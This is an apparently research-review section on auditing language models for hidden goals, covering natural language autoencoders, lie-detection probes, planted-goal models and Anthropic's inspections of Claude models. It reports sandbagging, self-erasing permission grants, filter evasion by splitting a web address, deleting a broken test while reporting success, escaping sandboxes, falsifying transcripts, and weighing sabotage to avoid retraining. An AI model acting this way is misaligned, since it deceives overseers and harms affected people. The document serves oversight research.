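Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced such errors in NLAs for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. After 500 rounds of normal training, they added 50 in which a language model judge rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. This made checkable claims substantially more accurate, but using the judge throughout training made the descriptions vague. The judge could mark only claims it could verify, so the improvement may not carry over to claims about Qwen3-8B's thoughts.

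More training can also make an NLA less useful. Bazzani and Mossing tested, for example, whether descriptions revealed when a book was written or what method the model had used on a maths problem. Scores on both tests rose over the first 100 rounds and later fell, while reconstruction kept improving. The verbalizer may drop information an auditor wants if something else, such as a quotation from the text, is more useful for rebuilding the activation.

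*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a similar problem in an earlier system by Chalnev. The system's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, yet simple linear probes classified the same activations better. A description can be distinctive enough to identify an activation without conveying what that activation represents.

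The other main limit is the compute that NLAs need. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so covering a transcript of 10,000 tokens would take about five million tokens. Most of the training for a model with 27 billion parameters took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. Averaging the activations over a stretch of text reduces the compute needed to cover a transcript. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, averaging helped reveal lies that ran over many tokens, as long as the stretch was no longer than the lie. It made a secret word harder to find, because the word showed up mainly at the start of the model's reply. Averaging could also hide a goal that was active only briefly.

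However, an auditor may not need a new NLA for every version of a model. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), NLAs made for four base models worked unchanged on twelve fine-tuned copies, each trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The NLAs' descriptions included the word at 14 to 27 per cent of positions. A secret word is much simpler than a goal, but the base models the NLAs were made for had not been trained to hide one.

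### Probes for deception

Another way to look for a hidden goal is to ask the model whether it has one and use a probe to judge whether it is lying. The best-known probes for this come from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). They trained the probes on models instructed to be honest or deceptive, and tested them on models that deceived without being told to (*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, 2026), for instance about insider trading.

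An earlier study reported catching at least 96 per cent of deceptive answers with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work and found an error in the code that set the alarm threshold. Correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73.2 per cent.

**Models trained to lie**

Cooney and colleagues, at the AI Security Institute, then trained 13 models to hold a belief and deny it. One believed its user was a woman. It used feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French, but claimed not to know the user's gender. The hidden beliefs appeared openly in the models' chains of thought, so the researchers could check that the denials were lies.

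The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged, so guessing gives 0.5. On models told to lie, three detectors that read activations or output probabilities had median scores between 0.81 and 0.85. On models trained to lie, the two older detectors, including the Goldowsky-Dill probe, scored 0.52 and 0.50, and a new probe scored 0.65. A fourth detector, a language model that read the chain of thought, scored 0.82 on the trained models, partly because the researchers had selected models whose beliefs were visible in their chain of thought.

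Cooney and colleagues judged it plausible that lie detectors could give auditors another useful clue. They also considered whether detectors could support claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G" with at least 95 per cent confidence, which is close to verifying a goal. They judged this "well out of reach for current methods".

**Larger probes**

Four months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, did much better on seven hidden-goal models from the same study and one of their own. They trained probes on about 163,000 transcripts to read several layers and many tokens together. They then tested how well the probes could distinguish a model's false denial of its own goal from its true denials of goals it didn't have. The probes' AUROC, where guessing gives 0.5, was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight models. It was 0.81 and 0.83 for the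 two models with a belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 for the model that deliberately did badly at maths.

For these models, a much simpler method that used only output probabilities did about as well as the probe, which read the activations. The researchers asked each model whether it had answered truthfully, and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting a lie and denying one. The median AUROC was 0.913 with this method and 0.908 with the probe.

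**Example: asking in the wrong setting**

The eighth model recommends renting computer chips from Bird Labs, a fictional company, but only when it is told in its instructions that the user is an enterprise customer. It behaves normally for free users. It denies to both groups that it has this goal.

The probe caught 94 per cent of the false denials when an enterprise customer asked, with a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent. When a free user asked, it caught only 2 per cent at the same false-alarm rate, which is no better than chance. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character the model plays for free users may not "believe" it has the goal. An auditor who used the probe while posing as a free user would miss almost all of the false denials.

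The maths model may be a similar case. The AUROC for its denials rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour.

A model might also have a dangerous aim that it doesn't lie about. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compares two models that behave with equal hostility, one that knows it is being deceptive and one that believes its conduct is justified. In some middle layers, a probe flagged the deceptive model 96 per cent of the time, the self-justifying model 21 per cent, and the ordinary model they were based on 33 per cent.

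Probes also struggle to detect kinds of deception they weren't trained on. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), a probe trained on one dataset had AUROCs of 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading tests and 0.606 on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Probes trained on examples from each test scored 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869. The activations contained the necessary information, but the original probe had learned the wrong direction. Developers have no examples of a real hidden aim, so they can't fix this by training on them.

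### Results across 56 models

The Marks game covers one goal. Sheshadri and colleagues compared tools over a wider range, using their 56 models. Their auditing agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses and won if any of them was right.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many automatically written texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
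| Chat, plus many samples in which the model writes the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many replies whose opening words someone else has chosen | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't require access to activations. They put the model in unusual situations where its training not to confess may not apply. For example, one model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. When it had to write the user's lines, it invented users who worked at Anthropic.

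Tools that read or edit activations raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and then imitated the rewritten replies. On the models trained with KTO, the same tools lowered the rate by between 3 and 4 percentage points. The agent sometimes had the right evidence but couldn't use it. For example, SAE features pointed to programming problems in a model that cheats on coding tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

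Sheshadri and colleagues report one clear success for SAEs. Chat alone exposed a model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. Adding an SAE raised this to 8, while two of the tools that don't need the model's activations raised it to 15.

### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden goal, and an audit finds nothing.

Let p be the chance before the audit and d the detection rate, and assume the audit never raises a false alarm. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a model with a clean result still has a hidden goal:

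p × (1 − d) ÷ [p × (1 − d) + (1 − p)]

If 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden goal, a method with a detection rate of 15 per cent, about the best NLA result without training data, finds 15 of them. The other 985 models pass, including 85 with a hidden goal, so the risk that a model has a hidden goal falls from 10 per cent before the audit to 8.6 per cent among those that pass. With a detection rate of 95 per cent, 905 models pass and 5 of them have a hidden goal, so the risk falls to about 0.6 per cent.

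| Detection rate | Risk after a clean audit, starting from 1% | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.97% | 9.7% | 49% |
| 15% | 0.85% | 8.6% | 46% |
| 42% | 0.58% | 6.1% | 37% |
| 95% | 0.05% | 0.6% | 4.8% |

A developer could make up for a weak audit by repeating it. If each audit had an independent 15 per cent chance of finding a planted goal, 19 audits that found nothing would be slightly stronger evidence that there was none than one audit with a 95 per cent chance that also found nothing. But repeated audits share blind spots, so 19 that all examined the wrong layer might provide little more evidence than one.

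An audit's false alarm rate matters much more when the audit flags a model than when it finds nothing. If a method caught 15 per cent of 100 models with a hidden goal and also flagged 2 per cent of 900 sound models, it would raise 15 correct alarms and 18 false ones.

There is little evidence about false alarms in full audits. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues gave an Anthropic researcher five models to assess with the help of an automated auditor. Three had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work, and two were benign. He classified all five correctly within two hours, putting the chance of sabotage above 97 per cent for each saboteur and below 50 per cent for each benign model. The automated auditor alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because summaries of thousands of transcripts omitted clear evidence from individual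 ones.

The result is encouraging, but the saboteurs were not trained to hide what they did. Two benign models are also too few to estimate the false-alarm rate reliably, since a method that wrongly flagged half of all benign models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

### Whether planted goals resemble real ones

These calculations assume that auditors would find a real hidden goal as often as a planted one. Critics doubt this, mainly because researchers plant goals by training models briefly on narrow material, which can leave obvious traces that a goal acquired gradually might not leave.

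To test how much the training method matters, Szablewski and colleagues used seven methods to give small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Even so, four interpretability tools revealed the quirk much more easily in some models than in others. Models were often among the hardest to read when the quirk had been worked into the original training process, which is probably closer to how a real goal would arise.

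Quirks were even harder to identify in new models that the researchers trained on the outputs of models that already had a quirk. With one tool, which answers questions about activations, the researchers identified the quirk 41.1 per cent of the time in the original models and 16.3 per cent in the new ones. The tools also worked best when the researchers could compare a model with a version that had no quirk, but nobody has such a version of a frontier model with an unknown goal.

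These models had only about a billion parameters and trivial quirks, so the figures may not apply to large models with dangerous aims. But AuditBench shows a similar spread in a much larger model. Averaged across tools, agents succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time on the easiest type of model and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, although both types had the same 14 behaviours. No simple rule seems to predict which models will be easy to audit. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), the J-lens revealed less in models with a planted gender bias if they had kept more of their original conversational quality. It revealed more in models with a planted race bias if they were more accurate at their task.

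Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested the tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, an open model misjudged the range of a function in 26 of 30 runs when its inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were renamed "a" and "b". An AI agent had to predict whether such changes would alter a model's behaviour. NLAs, SAEs and the question-answering tool had all helped in games with planted behaviours, but here none of them made the agent's predictions better than reading the transcript did. The NLA descriptions often mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but explicitly linked them for only 0.6 per cent of the changes that altered behaviour. Most of these behaviours were ordinary mistakes and habits, so the results are indirect evidence about goals.

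Planted goals could also be harder to find than real ones. Researchers train many of these models not to confess, which ordinary training might never do. Cooney and colleagues examined seven existing families of such models and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. A lie detector would fail on a model without such a belief because there would be no lie to find. Cooney and colleagues also argue that a model with a dangerous goal may have to be aware of it in many situations to pursue it without getting caught. That would give a probe more chances to detect the goal than to detect a planted quirk about Italian food.

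The usual defence of planted goals is that no other test has a known answer, and that they show which tools work better than others. Sheshadri and colleagues and Szablewski and colleagues both recommend testing every tool on models made in many different ways. That would improve the tests, but a success rate on planted goals would still not be a detection rate for real ones. Until someone finds a real hidden goal to test against, a developer using the Bayes calculation should enter the results from the hardest planted models and treat even those as a guess at the real detection rate.

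## Inspections of frontier models before and after release

Developers can also use these tools on the models they sell, but they have no known answer to check the results against. Anthropic routinely inspects its models this way, and its system cards for two 2026 models each contain about 30 pages on what happened inside the model while it broke rules or was being tested. Most of the findings concern misbehaviour that people could also observe without looking inside the model. It is less clear how often Anthropic learned something new from the inspections or did anything differently because of them.

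### Rule-breaking by Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Mythos 5

In April 2026 Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the general public, mainly because of its skill at hacking. The model's *System Card* (2026) covers its internals at length, though much of this work used early versions that misbehaved more than the final one.

While they were still training the model, researchers regularly took samples of its transcripts and searched them with an SAE. They had chosen features in advance for concepts such as deception, distress and reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. The search worked like this:

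1. For each transcript, record the highest value that each chosen feature reached.
2. Flag the transcript if a value falls in the top 1 per cent, compared with a reference set.
3. Have Claude group the flagged transcripts and discard the uninteresting groups, such as those where the model was only reading about deception.
4. Read the most worrying of the rest by hand.

In one flagged transcript, the model searched its file system for the criteria used to score its task while a feature for "strategic manipulation" was active. In another, the model had to delete some files, but a bug had left it without a tool to delete them. It emptied the files instead, and a feature for guilt and shame became active as it considered this. The solution was valid, but the researchers worried that training on such episodes could teach the model to ignore restrictions even when it represents doing so as wrong.

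**A search for credentials**

In a third case, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit a signed change, but the model had no signing credentials. It searched the files for some, then tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. A feature for security risks grew stronger as the model continued, and descriptions from an NLA's verbalizer mentioned extracting secrets. Both tools suggested that the model represented its actions as risky, but neither gave clear evidence that it represented them as wrong.

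The researchers then steered the model with a feature for "unsafe and risky code". Both suppressing and amplifying the feature reduced the search for credentials, so the feature did not simply drive that behaviour. When the feature was suppressed, the model tried ordinary methods and never considered looking in memory, whereas when it was amplified, the model called the task unsafe and refused. In some other settings, moderate amplification increased the misbehaviour and stronger amplification reduced it.

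Anthropic thinks such features represent both the forbidden act and disapproval of it. A developer therefore can't assume that turning down a feature with an alarming name will make a model safer, or that a model is more dangerous if the feature is often active. Unexpectedly, steering the model towards peacefulness also made it take more destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, and spend less time thinking before it acted. Steering it towards frustration or paranoia made it take fewer destructive actions.

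**Example: the leaked answer**

In rare cases, early versions of Mythos Preview broke a rule and then hid the fact. In one case, the model had instructions not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task.

| What the model did | What the tools indicated |
|---|---|
| Wrote a search that was too broad while fixing another problem | No worrying features |
| Saw the answer, 0.917, in the results | Features for cheating, for having privileged information and for a "point of no return" |
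| Reasoned in writing that it hadn't meant to look | Features for rationalising theft and for "just following orders" |
| Submitted the answer with a deliberately wide margin of error | Features for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation |

Anyone who read the model's chain of thought would have caught the last step, because the model wrote that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight". The internal evidence was more useful for the first step, where the absence of worrying features suggested that it was an accident. But SAEs miss many concepts, so a feature's absence is fairly weak evidence.

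The tools added more in another case, where the model gave itself permissions it wasn't supposed to have and made the code that did this erase itself afterwards. The model's stated reason, keeping later file comparisons tidy, was plausible, but the verbalizer's output for the same step was "cleanup to avoid detection". Even here the transcript contained a warning, because the model had called its own method "sneaky". Anthropic did not observe such cover-ups in the final version.

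**Lies and mistakes**

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) describes a much larger effort. The two are the same model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards and went on general release. For most of the later stages of training, Anthropic ran probes on every transcript. An AI investigator then used an NLA to examine the flagged transcripts, looking for places where the model's activations didn't match its stated reasoning.

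In one test, the model had instructions not to access the internet, and a filter blocked its first attempt to do so. It wrote that it would just check whether the network was reachable, but its next command split the web address into pieces that the filter wouldn't recognise. The NLA's description called this a trick to get past the filter. In another test, someone asked about an image that was missing from the conversation. The model described the image in detail, while the NLA's descriptions repeatedly mentioned fabrication.

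The transcript alone shows that the description of the image was false, since there was no image. The NLA added evidence that the model represented the description as false, which makes it closer to a lie than a mistake. The distinction matters to a developer because a model that knowingly invents things has a problem with honesty, which calls for a different remedy than training it to read its inputs better.

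### How often models suspect a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would otherwise, as the blackmail experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggested. Anthropic therefore tries to measure how often its models identify a situation as a possible test.

Anthropic had an AI auditor test Mythos Preview in a wide range of simulated scenarios. Researchers removed those that openly mentioned testing, then applied the verbalizer to the token just before each of the model's replies, where a model often stores information about what it is going to write. An AI judge searched the verbalizer's descriptions for mentions of a test.

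In one scenario, a simulated credit union customer hinted at suicide while asking to add a beneficiary to an account. The model gently offered the number of a crisis line. Its written reasoning treated the customer as a person in distress, but the verbalizer's text described an AI safety test. The reply was good, but it doesn't show whether a real customer would have received the same care.

Anthropic has also published rates from NLAs on two coding tests and on ordinary conversations.

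| What Anthropic examined | Share with signs that the model suspected a test |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, single turns in simulated audits | 7.6% |
| Mythos Preview, whole conversations in the same audits | 28.7% |
| Mythos Preview, single turns in real coding sessions at Anthropic | about 0.3% |
| Claude, a test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Claude, problems in SWE-bench Verified, a public set of coding tasks | 26% |
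| Claude, real conversations on claude.ai | under 1% |

The first row includes a minority of cases where the model mentioned its suspicion in writing, and it leaves out another 9.4 per cent of turns that the judge couldn't classify. The second row counts only suspicion that the model didn't mention. The two rows differ mainly because a conversation has many turns. If each turn has a 7 per cent chance of being suspicious and the turns are independent, a conversation with five turns has about a 30 per cent chance of containing at least one suspicious turn. Comparisons between models are therefore valid only if they use the same unit, either turns or conversations.

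The low rates in real use show that the NLA doesn't produce talk of tests wherever researchers apply it. This check is limited, because real coding sessions rarely involve blackmail or a plan to shut the model down, and Anthropic acknowledges that false signs of suspicion might be more common in real situations with higher stakes.

**Three measures that disagree**

For Mythos 5, Anthropic compared three ways of measuring the model's suspicion that it was being tested, using the same transcripts. Researchers ran the NLA on 300 tokens from the model's turns and counted how many descriptions mentioned a test. They also ran probes on the same tokens. At the end of each transcript, they asked the model how likely it was that the conversation was artificial.

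All three measures were higher in simulated audits than in real use, and all three rose as the scenarios became less plausible, but the correlations between them were small. The researchers had built some audits from real coding sessions to make them more realistic. The probe scores for these audits were about the same as for real sessions, so a developer who had only the probes would have thought the problem largely solved. By the other two measures, the model was still much more suspicious than in real use.

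Anthropic's two explanations are that each method may detect a different kind of suspicion, or that some of the methods may be noisy or faulty. It also notes that some scenarios can't be made realistic. In one, the model finds a note from an earlier copy of itself with advice on undermining the security of its sandbox. If the model would suspect a test even when this really happened, the simulation is a fair guide to its behaviour. Anthropic can't check whether it would, because it has no real transcripts with such high stakes.

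**Whether suspicion changes behaviour**

Researchers subtracted three directions for evaluation awareness from an early version of Mythos Preview and repeated the audits. The directions were for being tested, being monitored and behaving differently when observed. Misbehaviour increased modestly, mostly because the model cooperated more with people who wanted to misuse it. Deception rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Even with the directions subtracted, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 did without steering.

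The results for Mythos 5 are harder to interpret:

- Subtracting the direction for behaving differently when observed reduced the suspicion that the model expressed in writing and increased misbehaviour.
- Subtracting the direction for monitoring increased misbehaviour but didn't significantly reduce suspicion.
- Subtracting the direction for being tested had no more effect than the controls, which were directions from irrelevant pairs of sentences, such as a train arriving and a train leaving.

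Some of the controls changed misbehaviour about as much as the most effective direction did, so part of the increase might come from disturbing the model in any way. The directions may also have effects beyond the concepts they are named for. Anthropic cites work by Aranguri and Bloom suggesting that the direction for being tested may also make a model more friendly and conversational, and it found the same in its own experiments.

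In the transcripts that changed most, the model often identified a concern in its written reasoning, then went ahead anyway or left the concern out of its answer. Anthropic infers that suspecting a test may do more to make the model act on its concerns than to make it notice them. If so, an auditor who checks only whether a model notices problems would overestimate how safely it behaves outside tests.

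**Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2**

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed version 5.1 on 9 November 2026. They are again one model in two forms, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The company reported a different measure for this model. An AI investigator with interpretability tools examined each audit transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal evidence connected the model's suspicion to a particular choice it made.

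*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 for evaluation awareness on 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. The post's main complaint is that the system card gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, suspecting an evaluation changes the model's behaviour. The complaint seems fair, because if the suspicion shaped a choice in 43 per cent of audits, the audits are a poor guide to real use unless somebody knows what the model would have chosen otherwise.

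A test without access to the model's internals gives a rough idea of the direction. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave models a task they could pass by cheating, then added a line to the prompt stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With the line added, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took a couple of days and this comparison used a single task, so peralice calls the result very tentative.

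### Working for the grader

During training, a separate program, often another AI model, scores the model's work. The model could learn to get high scores without doing the task well, and this may not show in its chain of thought.

The Mythos Preview card describes a task where the instructions forbade macros, which are small scripts that automate steps in a program. The model used them anyway, and at the top of its code it defined a variable called "No_macro_used", set it to "True" and never used it. The model wrote nothing about scoring, but the verbalizer described the variable as a signal to potential checkers and possibly a way to evade detection. In another task, the model deleted a test that its changes had broken and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The verbalizer's text referred to a grader on about 10 per cent of the tokens. The SAE had no feature for this, which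 Anthropic attributes to the method's limits.

The researchers went further with Mythos 5, using a somewhat different version of the model. They ran the NLA on 50 random tokens from each coding transcript and had Claude decide whether the model was only aware of a grader or was trying to exploit it. Awareness alone was more common. Exploitation appeared almost entirely in training tasks that Anthropic had already classed as high risk, where another model judged the work. In these tasks, awareness of the grader increased during training. A monitor that read only the chain of thought also detected an increase, but flagged far fewer transcripts.

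NLAs can invent things, so the researchers checked the results with probes, which gave higher scores to the transcripts that the NLA had picked out. Then they subtracted directions for awareness of the grader and watched what changed. Three habits became less common:

- describing minor decisions as judgement calls
- drawing attention to its own good conduct
- announcing that it had followed the user's instructions.

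The model's scores from the grader also fell, as expected if it had learned these habits to please the grader. This is one of the better-supported findings in either system card, because it rests on a text description, a second method and an intervention. It also shows something the chain of thought mostly left out. But the effects were minor. Steering mainly changed how the model presented its work, and awareness of a grader was rare in real coding sessions.

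### What the inspections changed

The clearest practical success involved a fault that nobody had planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and NLAs helped researchers find the training data responsible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues supported their case studies from that model's audit with independent methods, such as varying the prompt. A developer who knows which data causes a fault can correct or remove that data. Anthropic's account doesn't mention a repair, so the case shows only that inspection can find a repairable fault. Yudkowsky's item 26 concerns a much harder problem, dangerous plans in more capable systems.

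Anthropic also states in both system cards that it sometimes fixed training problems that the monitoring had revealed. It never used feature or probe scores directly in training, so it avoided most of the selection effect described in Yudkowsky's item 27.

Anthropic made no changes to training in direct response to concerns about awareness of graders. Researchers tried to explain why Mythos Preview became more prone to cheating on tasks and exceeding its instructions later in training. They couldn't trace either change to particular features, partly because a feature's effects on behaviour often changed during training. In some cases, an ordinary text search of the training data found examples that had rewarded very similar behaviour.

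Internal inspection had little influence on decisions about release. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public mainly because of its skill at hacking, which the company measured by testing the model. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on the same day as the card, concluded that the model probably had no dangerous, coherent goals of its own. The conclusion was based mostly on audits, records of real use, monitoring of training data, tests of the model's ability to keep secrets and experience with earlier models. In one sentence about internal inspection, the company writes that it is "further reassured" by the "limited amount" it had done on recent models.

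Anthropic rated the overall risk as very low, though higher than for previous models. It later raised the rating to low. When it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after several incidents in which its models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. The company therefore changed its assessment because of the models' behavior rather than anything an inspection found inside them.

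The inspections had given some warning. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its activations showed awareness of breaking rules as it did so. Anthropic still released the model and remained fairly confident that it could test for major problems.

### Investigations after an incident

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four occasions when Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

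Anthropic found three of the incidents by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a group of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and staff found the fourth incident only while preparing material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs such as web addresses and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

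Searching text at this scale is affordable, but running NLAs on so many transcripts would cost far too much. Even a developer with good tools for reading activations would need another way to choose which transcripts to use them on.

**Mythos 5 and the AI Security Institute**

A more serious incident happened in July 2026, when the UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5's hacking skills and deliberately gave it internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

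Researchers at the institute rebuilt the situation in a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, report that the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

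The model's written reasoning alone can't show what it believed. It may have believed a bad argument, or it may have written an excuse for what it was going to do anyway. Reading its activations might help, for instance by showing whether it represented the developer as a real person while writing that the developer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers don't wait to find out. They advise treating such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

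Newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this is because training improved or because the models were aware of being tested. A reliable measure of whether models suspect they are being tested could resolve this, but existing measures give conflicting results.

**The break-in at Hugging Face**

In the same month, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts, which contained the agents' written reasoning.

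In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, the blogger Henry (2026) reports that the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" appear in neither METR's 91-page report nor OpenAI's own 51-page report. The published accounts contain no sign that anyone at OpenAI looked at the model's internals, though someone may have done so. METR could not question the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that OpenAI's researchers couldn't either.

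The transcripts were an imperfect record. The agents had researched how to falsify, edit or delete them, believing that a scorer would read them. METR found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful falsifications, all on a small scale, and it couldn't rule out having missed better ones.

Activations might provide a record that agents can't edit, but developers don't usually save them because they take up far more space than text. They can be recomputed later by running the model over the transcript, but this requires the weights, and a falsified transcript would give the activations for the wrong text. To guard against falsified transcripts, a developer would have to record some activations, or at least the output of a few probes, while the agents are running.

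Henry concludes that no one had read the model, though it may have been readable. He concedes that the tools are at an early stage, and quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team, who wrote in December 2025 that most techniques struggle with large models that work as agents and reason at length. No one has shown that reading this model would have revealed the break-in sooner. However, OpenAI concluded that the chain-of-thought monitor it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running.

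### Ground truth, replication and missed cases

In one audit of Mythos 5, a simulated user led the model through a ritual of "releasing" its commitment to safety, then asked whether it would agree to retraining that would stop it from releasing that commitment again. The model calmly declined and said it would not sabotage anything or deceive its evaluators. On the same tokens, the NLA's descriptions included "weighing sabotage to avoid its own dissolution of awareness" and presented the company as an adversary.

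If the descriptions are accurate, they show something very close to the hidden aim that verification is supposed to find. But they may equally reflect the topic of the conversation, which was resisting retraining, because an NLA can pick up ideas that the model hasn't adopted. Anthropic warns against treating them as the model's real attitude, and points out that the model showed no serious resistance or sabotage. That caution is reasonable, but the finding remains unresolved, because a model hiding such an aim would behave the same way and there is no independent record of the model's attitude.

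Two tools can also give different readings of the same event. When a safety filter stopped Mythos Preview from writing a dangerous setting into a script, the model agreed that the filter was right and then planned a way around it. Features for evasion and secrecy were active, but the verbalizer's text presented the plan as legitimate. Anthropic suggests that the model represented the plan as avoiding a check but not as wrong, though one of the tools may instead be inaccurate.

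**Outside checks**

Anthropic trained these models, built most of the tools, ran the inspections and chose which examples to publish. Other researchers can test its methods on open models, but they can't reproduce its findings on Claude without access to the weights. The AI Security Institute's replications concerned the model's behaviour and reasoning. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reviews how transparent and verifiable the system card is and compares it with earlier cards and with those of OpenAI and Google. It wasn't intended to evaluate the models.

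**How many problems an inspection misses**

The system cards describe problems that the inspections found, so they can't be used to tell how many the inspections missed. Ecologists face a similar difficulty when they count the fish in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, and estimate the total from the share of marked fish in a second catch.

Suppose that probes find 60 transcripts with serious misbehaviour, an NLA finds 50, and 30 are found by both. The NLA found half of the probes' 60 cases. If it also found half of all cases, there are about 100 in total, and the two methods, which together found 80, missed about 20.

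The calculation works only if the methods search independently. Anthropic mostly ran its NLA investigator on transcripts that the probes or other methods had already flagged, so a case that nothing had flagged would usually not have reached the NLA. Even with independent searches, the estimate would leave out any kind of misbehaviour that neither method can detect.

The search of 481 million transcripts comes closer to measuring a miss rate, since it found all four incidents that Anthropic already knew about. But with only four known incidents, a search that misses half of all incidents would still find all of them about 6 per cent of the time. The search also looked for break-ins, which leave traces in the text. To get a comparable figure for the internal monitors, a developer could mix in transcripts from models with planted goals, without telling the people or AI systems reviewing the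 results, and count how many they catch.

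## Whether reading tools keep pace with new models

A miss rate measured on one model would soon be out of date. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and had released its third successor by 9 November, an average of one new version about every ten weeks. At OpenAI, eight weeks separated the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) from the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Whether opacity is shrinking fast enough depends on how quickly the tools improve compared with the models, and a result from a single model can't show either rate.

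### The lag between a release and a look inside

The easiest measure of pace is the time between a model's release and a major published study of its internals. Each lag below uses the exact dates and is rounded to the nearest month.

| Model | Release | Study | Published | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | February 2019 | Indirect-object circuit | November 2022 | 45 months |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | SAE with 16 million features | June 2024 | 15 months |
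| Claude 3 Sonnet | March 2024 | SAEs with up to 34 million features | May 2024 | 3 months |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | November 2024 | Attribution graphs | March 2025 | 5 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 (not to the general public) | SAE and NLA inspections | April 2026 | None |

The lag between a model's announcement and the published inspection of it has shrunk from almost four years to zero. Anthropic published its inspection of Mythos Preview on the day it announced the model, and had done much of the work during training.

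The lag shortened partly because Anthropic's staff study their own company's models and don't have to wait for a release, as the outsiders who studied GPT-2 did. The first row also overstates the early lag, because researchers had applied the logit lens to GPT-2 by 2020. Outsiders can never use these tools on a closed model, because they don't get the weights.

The lag is also no longer informative, because it can't fall much below zero. A developer could inspect every future model before release and still understand less of each one than of the model before it.

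The share of a model's behaviour that people can explain matters more, but nobody has measured it consistently across successive models. The figures for GPT-2 small and Claude 3.5 Haiku measure different things, and for Mythos Preview Anthropic described selected episodes without giving a share. Researchers counted how often attribution graphs gave satisfying insight into Haiku, and repeating that count on each later model would have shown whether that rate was changing.

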